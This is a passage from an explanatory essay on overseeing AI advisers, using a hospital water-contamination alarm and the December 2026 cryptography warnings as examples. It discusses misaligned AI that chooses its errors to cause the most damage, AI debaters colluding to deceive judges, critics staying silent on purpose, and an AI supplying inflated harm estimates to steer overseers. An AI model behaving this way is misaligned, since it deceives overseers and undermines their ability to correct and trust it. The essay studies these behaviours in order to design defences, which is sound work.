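The debate can continue inside the chosen paper. Alice breaks her claim about the paper into smaller claims, and Bob picks one. They repeat this until a person can judge the chosen claim directly. With three such levels, if Alice's original claim is false, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending on a falsehood, so about 300 runs would catch the lie 99% of the time. By comparison, if every claim had 99 parts, checking everything would take nearly a million judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no method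 that uses human judgement only to get verdicts can do substantially better.

Their guarantee holds only if the claim breaks into parts by an agreed rule, a person judges the last part correctly, and Bob really tries to win. The ban on fragile arguments also means that some true claims lose, because they have only fragile support. A 100-step proof is fragile in this sense, since one bad step ruins it. The hospital's system might be right about the pipes because of one subtle reading, and it would then lose the debate under these rules.

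Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption that people check correctly. They treat a conversation with a single AI as an *interactive proof*, a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and accepts its claim only after enough checks. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does so. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

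1 − c(1 − q)

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it once enough checks have passed to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit, such as 5%. This limit holds whatever strategy the AI uses, including deception.

Suppose a false claim fails at least a quarter of its checks, as in the papers' example. If the person is 99% reliable, 11 passed checks are enough to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%. More checks would lower that chance further, but a true claim must also pass every check, so more true claims would fail. If the AI gives an adequate answer 99% of the time, a true claim passes all 11 checks at least 80% of the time, so acceptance has a likelihood ratio of at least 80 / 5, or 16. If the person is only 90% reliable, 12 checks are needed and the guaranteed ratio falls to 5.

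The strength of the guarantee depends on q. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements. If the schedule breaks just one of 20 requirements, even a perfect checker would need 59 random draws to reach the 5% limit, so checking all 20 would be quicker. Random checks save work when a single error would show up in many of the possible checks. For instance, a person can test whether an AI has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly by multiplying a random column of zeros and ones by the AI's answer, then by the two original tables in turn, and comparing the results. A wrong answer passes this test at most half the time, however small the error, so it passes five tests with fresh random columns at most about 3% of the time.

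The hospital's alarm has no such structure. The managers could check at random whether the sensor readings the system cites are genuine, which would expose invented evidence. Those checks would not test the inference from the readings to the bacteria, and no theorem establishes how often a false alarm would fail them. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one AI questioned another about expert-level questions. The answers that survived were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models but not others.

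### Agreement between similar models

If the critic agrees with the adviser, or several AI judges reach the same verdict, the managers may feel that they have several opinions. Errors that the models share can make this misleading. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n correlated ones is roughly

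n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

which for ten judges is about 3.5.

The loss is greater for unanimous verdicts on a single claim. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If two judges agree, the likelihood ratio is 16 when their errors are independent, but only 9 when their errors have a correlation of 0.21. If ten judges agree, the ratio is about a million with independent errors, but about 150 with the same correlation under a beta-binomial model, a standard way to model shared errors. The figure depends on how the errors are shared, and Hossain and colleagues found that this pattern also affects which way of counting votes works best.

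Better models don't solve this problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. Using judges from different companies probably helps, but Hossain and colleagues found strong dependence even between leading models from different providers. A different type of judge may not be independent either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically to make such judgments.

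Shared errors weaken debate as well, because a critic can't object to a mistake it would make itself. In the debates between copies of Opus 4.6, the critic agreed with 24 of the 47 wrong answers and 70 of the 72 right ones, so its agreement had a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. The managers should check a specific objection, but they shouldn't be greatly reassured when a copy of their own system has none.

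Panels of different models can do better. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, while in panels of seven drawn from different models it rose from 58% to 64%. Outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones in the identical panels, but gave up wrong answers more often in the mixed panels. The researchers also gave the mixed panels different personas, so the variety of models may not explain all of the improvement.

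A critic may also stay silent on purpose. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and two copies of a misaligned adviser would have the same reason to do so. The hospital could secretly test its critic too, by including alarms that the hospital knows are false and recording how often the critic objects.

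## When should the overseer act on the recommendation?

The alarm alone raised the hospital managers' credence from 1% to 8.6%, and a favourable verdict after a debate might raise it to 30%. Whether either figure justifies acting depends on how much they would gain by acting if the alarm is true and lose if it is false.

### The threshold

Let p be the managers' credence. Let B be how much better off they would be for following the advice if it is right, and L how much worse off if it is wrong, both compared with ignoring it. Following the advice has an expected gain of

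pB − (1 − p)L

which is positive when

p > L / (B + L)

Some acts have the same downside C whether or not the advice is right, and prevent harm H if it is right. Then the net benefit of acting on right advice, B, is H − C, and the loss from acting on wrong advice, L, is C. The threshold probability for acting is therefore C / H.

The hospital could respond to the alarm in several ways. With made-up figures in units of harm, three of them compare as follows:

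| Step | Gain if contaminated (B) | Loss if clean (L) | Threshold | Expected gain at 8.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottled water and tap filters for three days | 7.8 | 0.2 | 2.5% | +0.5 |
| Moving patients with weak immune systems | 15 | 2 | 11.8% | −0.5 |
| Moving every patient tonight | 40 | 60 | 60% | −51 |

If the chance that the pipes are contaminated is 8.6%, the managers should hand out bottled water and leave the patients where they are. Bottled water is cheap, and they can stop handing it out at any time. Moving everyone would kill some of the frailest patients, which nobody could undo if the pipes turned out to be clean. At 30%, the managers should also move the patients with weak immune systems, but not the others.

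### Waiting and partial checks

The threshold assumes that the managers must decide now. If a laboratory culture will settle the question in three days, they can also wait, and waiting costs them something only if the pipes are contaminated. Let D be the extra harm that the delay would then cause. Acting at once is better than waiting only if pD is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (D + L)

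Suppose three more days of exposure to contaminated water would cause 10 units of harm. The threshold for moving every patient tonight then rises from 60% to 86%. Bottled water would prevent 8 of those 10 units, which lowers D to 2 and raises the threshold to 97%. So even managers who fully accepted the system's 95% should wait for the culture before deciding whether to move every patient. They should switch to bottled water immediately, because it prevents harm during the wait.

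A quicker but less reliable test may also be worth buying. Imagine one that detects 80% of contaminated pipes and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Managers who would otherwise leave the vulnerable patients in place, and who would move them only after a positive result, can expect to gain

p × 0.8 × B − (1 − p) × 0.1 × L

At a credence of 8.6%, the quick test is worth 0.85 units, so they should give up at most that much to run it. A perfect test would be worth 1.29. A check is worth running only if some possible result would change what the overseer does. The quick test is therefore worth nothing for the decision to move every patient, because even a positive result would raise their credence only to 43%, below the 60% threshold.

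Learning about the adviser can have the same value. Suppose the 8.6% is an average over two equally likely possibilities. If other hospitals' records show many false alarms, the managers' credence should be 1%, and if they show few, it should be 16.2%. Only a credence of 16.2% would justify moving the vulnerable patients. Looking up the records before deciding is worth about 0.4 units.

### An adviser that chooses its recommendations

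The rule assumes that the adviser doesn't control the gain, the loss or the credence. But a misaligned adviser can choose which recommendations to make, and it will choose the false ones to do the most damage.

Suppose a hospital's system makes 100 recommendations a year and 95 are correct. The hospital gains 4 units from acting on each correct one. If a recommendation is wrong, the hospital loses 1 unit in 99 of the 100 cases and 1,000 in the remaining case, for an average loss of about 11. Acting is therefore worthwhile on average if the system is right more than 11 / 15, or 73%, of the time. A 95% accurate system exceeds that threshold, and if its five errors fall at random, the hospital gains about 325 units a year. But a misaligned system can make the same number of errors and include the 1,000-unit case among them, in which case the hospital loses 624 units.

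The managers could avoid this by calculating the threshold for each recommendation separately. The expensive case has a threshold of 1,000 / 1,004, or 99.6%, so a record of 95% accuracy isn't enough. They should also use a lower credence in that case, since an adviser with different aims has the most reason to lie when the stakes are high.

This helps only if overseers know in which case a mistake would do more harm. The system may supply the estimates of B and L as well as the claim. If it reports that three patients will die unless the unit closes, it both lowers the threshold for closure and raises the managers' credence in contamination. Overseers should estimate the harm from being wrong themselves, or ask someone with no stake in the outcome. Where they can do neither, they need a limit on how much damage a wrong recommendation could do.

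### Delegating everything or one kind of decision

An overseer who receives many recommendations may want to let the adviser decide rather than approve each one. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when this makes sense if the adviser's values differ from the overseer's. They consider the adviser's accuracy, its alignment and its *reach*, meaning the decisions and options available to it.

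They prove that delegating every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. When the two share the same values, total trust is enough. When their values may differ, the overseer must be able to say that, if it learned exactly what the adviser believes and values, the adviser would share any preference the overseer then had between two acts. If this fails for any pair of acts, the overseer would rather make some decision between two such acts alone. The proof assumes that the adviser is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible decisions is wide enough to include such a choice.

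For a single kind of decision, the overseer can tolerate much more misalignment. The system in the earlier example is 90% confident of contamination when the pipes are contaminated and 20% confident when they are clean, with both equally likely. The managers count an outbreak as a loss of 10 and closing the unit as a loss of 4, so they want to close it when the chance of contamination is above 40%. Suppose the system gives less weight to disruption and counts closing as a loss of 3. It will close the unit above 30%, so it disagrees with the managers whenever the chance is between 30% and 40%. But its credence about these pipes is always either 20% or 90%, so it makes exactly the decisions the managers would want from it. If it counted closing as a loss of less than 2, it would close the unit every time, and the managers would gain nothing by delegating.

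An adviser's access to more options can also outweigh its misalignment. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each may open a box with an unknown payoff or leave it shut. Alice has access to three kinds of box, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67, and she leaves the last kind shut. Bob has access to the same three and two more, with averages of 2.5 and 5. If each kind is equally likely to come up, Alice gains an average of 0.67 per box on her own and 1.9 if Bob decides for her. She should therefore delegate even if Bob charges her a fee of 1 per box, which is a simple form of misalignment.

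Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that greater reach can also make delegation worse, because an adviser with more options has more harmful ones too. A system that controls the hospital's water heaters could kill bacteria faster than any engineer, but it could also scald a patient. The managers might reasonably let it choose which pipes to sample while they keep control of the heaters.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that an overseer could learn when to delegate by trying both delegating and not delegating, then comparing the results. They add that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise, since the overseer can tolerate fewer errors.

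### Capping the adviser's influence

Fudenberg and Liang study an overseer who can't tell whether an AI system is aligned, but can choose how much information to give it. In their example, doctors know that 40% of patients need a treatment, but a misaligned system can get the other 60% treated instead. Treating a patient who needs it gains 1, treating one who doesn't loses 1, and leaving a patient untreated counts as 0. The average results per patient are:

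| What the system can use | Misaligned system, worst case | Aligned system, best case | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the *distrust point*) | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |
| Data that separate just under 20% of patients from the rest (the *hedge point*) | −0.2 | 0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Data that separate 40% of patients from the rest (the *trust point*) | −0.6 | 0.4 | below 1/3 |

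At the distrust point, the doctors ignore the system and treat nobody, since most patients don't need the treatment. At the trust point, an aligned system can pick out exactly the patients who need it, but a misaligned one can do the most damage.

The hedge point works because the doctors know that 40% of all patients need treatment, and they treat a group only if they believe that at least half of its members need it. To get a group of 60% of patients treated, a misaligned system has to claim that at least 30% of all patients are in that group and need treatment, which is possible. To get a group of more than 80% treated, it would have to claim that more than 40% of all patients need treatment, which the doctors know is false. It can therefore mislead them only about the smaller group, which is less than 20% of patients. The cap reduces the worst harm by two thirds and the greatest benefit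 by half.

The right cap depends on how much the overseer already knows. Fudenberg and Liang compare a group in which 65% of patients need treatment with one in which 52% do. Without the system, the doctors would treat everyone in both groups. By the paper's formulas, they should start to restrict the system once the chance of misalignment passes 12.5% in the first group, but only once it passes 48% in the second. The doctors can learn less from the system about the first group, so they lose less by restricting it there.

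These thresholds compare the worst a misaligned system could do with the best an aligned one could do. An aligned system may find the new data useless and so bring the doctors no benefit. A real overseer should therefore become cautious at a lower chance of misalignment than the table gives, unless a misaligned system would also do much less harm than it could.

A hospital group could apply the same idea by letting its system close no more than one ward in twenty without separate evidence. If some wards matter much more than others, the group should cap the total harm that wrong closures could cause, not just their number, because a misaligned system would pick the wards that matter most.

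Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a way to set the level of caution from data. An AI agent proposes several actions and scores each one. Weaker overseers then score the same actions, and each action receives a penalty for how far their scores differ from the scores they give a safe default, such as doing nothing. The method picks the action with the highest value of

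agent's score − λ × penalty

where λ is the level of caution. After each decision, λ changes by an amount proportional to the observed loss (between 0 and 1) minus a target rate. With a target of 5%, a full loss raises λ by 19 times as much as a harmless decision lowers it. In the long run, the average loss can't exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that enough caution would always prevent harm.

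In tests on software tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was trying to cause harm. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the agent's reward. The violation rate was close to the target in both settings.

The guarantee limits only the average loss over many decisions, so one of the permitted losses could still be a disaster. The method also needs someone to notice each loss. If nobody can tell that a recommendation was wrong, the method will count the decision as harmless and allow less caution in later decisions. And it needs a safe default, which the hospital doesn't have tonight because keeping the unit open is dangerous if the alarm is true.

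### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

In December 2026, the public had to decide how to respond to a claim whose evidence it couldn't see. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on the 5th that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to resist future quantum computers.

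The US government had already warned on December 2 of the discoveries. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for codebreaking, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. In a joint statement, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

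Outsiders should be very confident that the weaknesses are real. AI had found such weaknesses before. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. The December warning also seems unlikely to have been a false alarm. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare", and an agency that rarely issues warnings can't be issuing many false ones.

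The companies benefit from looking capable, which is a reason for some suspicion. But they had given the details to government experts who could expose a false claim, and they are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. They are acting on their claim, more like an executive who buys shares in the company than one who praises it. An outsider who first thought there was a 5% chance that the weaknesses were real, and who considered all this 500 times as likely if they were real as if they weren't, should raise that estimate to 96%.

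Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed the discovery on December 3, before the companies spoke. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). But the NCSC had learned of the weakness from its US partner and had not found it independently. Suppose an outsider was then 90% confident that the discovery was real, and thought the NCSC would confirm a real discovery 90% of the time and a mistaken one 45% of the time, because it might repeat its partner's error. The confirmation would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise the outsider's confidence to 95%. If the NCSC had found the weakness independently, and would have reported a false one only 1% of the time, the ratio would have been 90 and the outsider's confidence would have risen to 99.9%.

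The confirmation was more useful for showing what the warning was about. On November 30, Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, and many people could have assumed that the NSA's warning referred to it. Whitehouse said the discovery concerned other algorithms that were already in use.

Outsiders know much less about which algorithms are weak and how soon anyone could exploit them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods on today's web, were affected. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem was probably in 256-bit elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such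 curve was "broken", a word cryptographers also use when the known attack is too slow to carry out. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Some of these clues may come from the same briefings, so they shouldn't count as independent reports.

Those who know the details have also acted differently. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own deadlines forward by years, while the NCSC kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. The NCSC may not expect attacks before then, or it may think organisations across a whole country can't move any faster.

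A partial check is possible in principle. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. A company could prove it had such an attack without revealing the method, by recovering the secret key for a public key that an outsider had chosen. But this proof would reveal which algorithm was weak, which the companies and the government want to hide. It also wouldn't work for an attack that is faster than earlier ones but still too slow to run.

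A firm can decide whether to switch early without knowing whether the weaknesses exist, as long as it can estimate the chance that someone will be able to read the messages it sends before its planned switch. Suppose it puts this chance at 10%, losing those secrets would cost it 100 units, and switching early would cost 5 units more than switching on schedule. The firm should switch early because 10% is above the 5% threshold at which the expected loss equals the extra cost.

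The extra cost can be this low because many organisations had to switch anyway. A US presidential order in June had already sped up the government's move. The new standards also protect against quantum computers, so switching early would have some value even if the AI discoveries came to nothing. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

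Waiting for more details is unusually harmful here. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A firm that switches next year can't protect the messages an adversary copied this year. Digital signatures are less urgent in this respect, because nobody can use a future attack to impersonate the firm today.

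The same 10% wouldn't justify replacing everything at once. Soghoian warns that a rushed switch would be far more expensive than a planned one and could take important systems offline. If the disruption caused a loss of 40 units, the threshold would be 40%. The firm should start with the secrets it must keep longest and test each change before making the next.

The recommendation is also hard to exploit. The standards were public before these discoveries, so no AI system invented them to suit its own aims. The NSA's many critics would suspect it of steering people towards codes it can break, but Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography too. The hospital is less protected against exploitation, because its system both raises the alarm and proposes the response.
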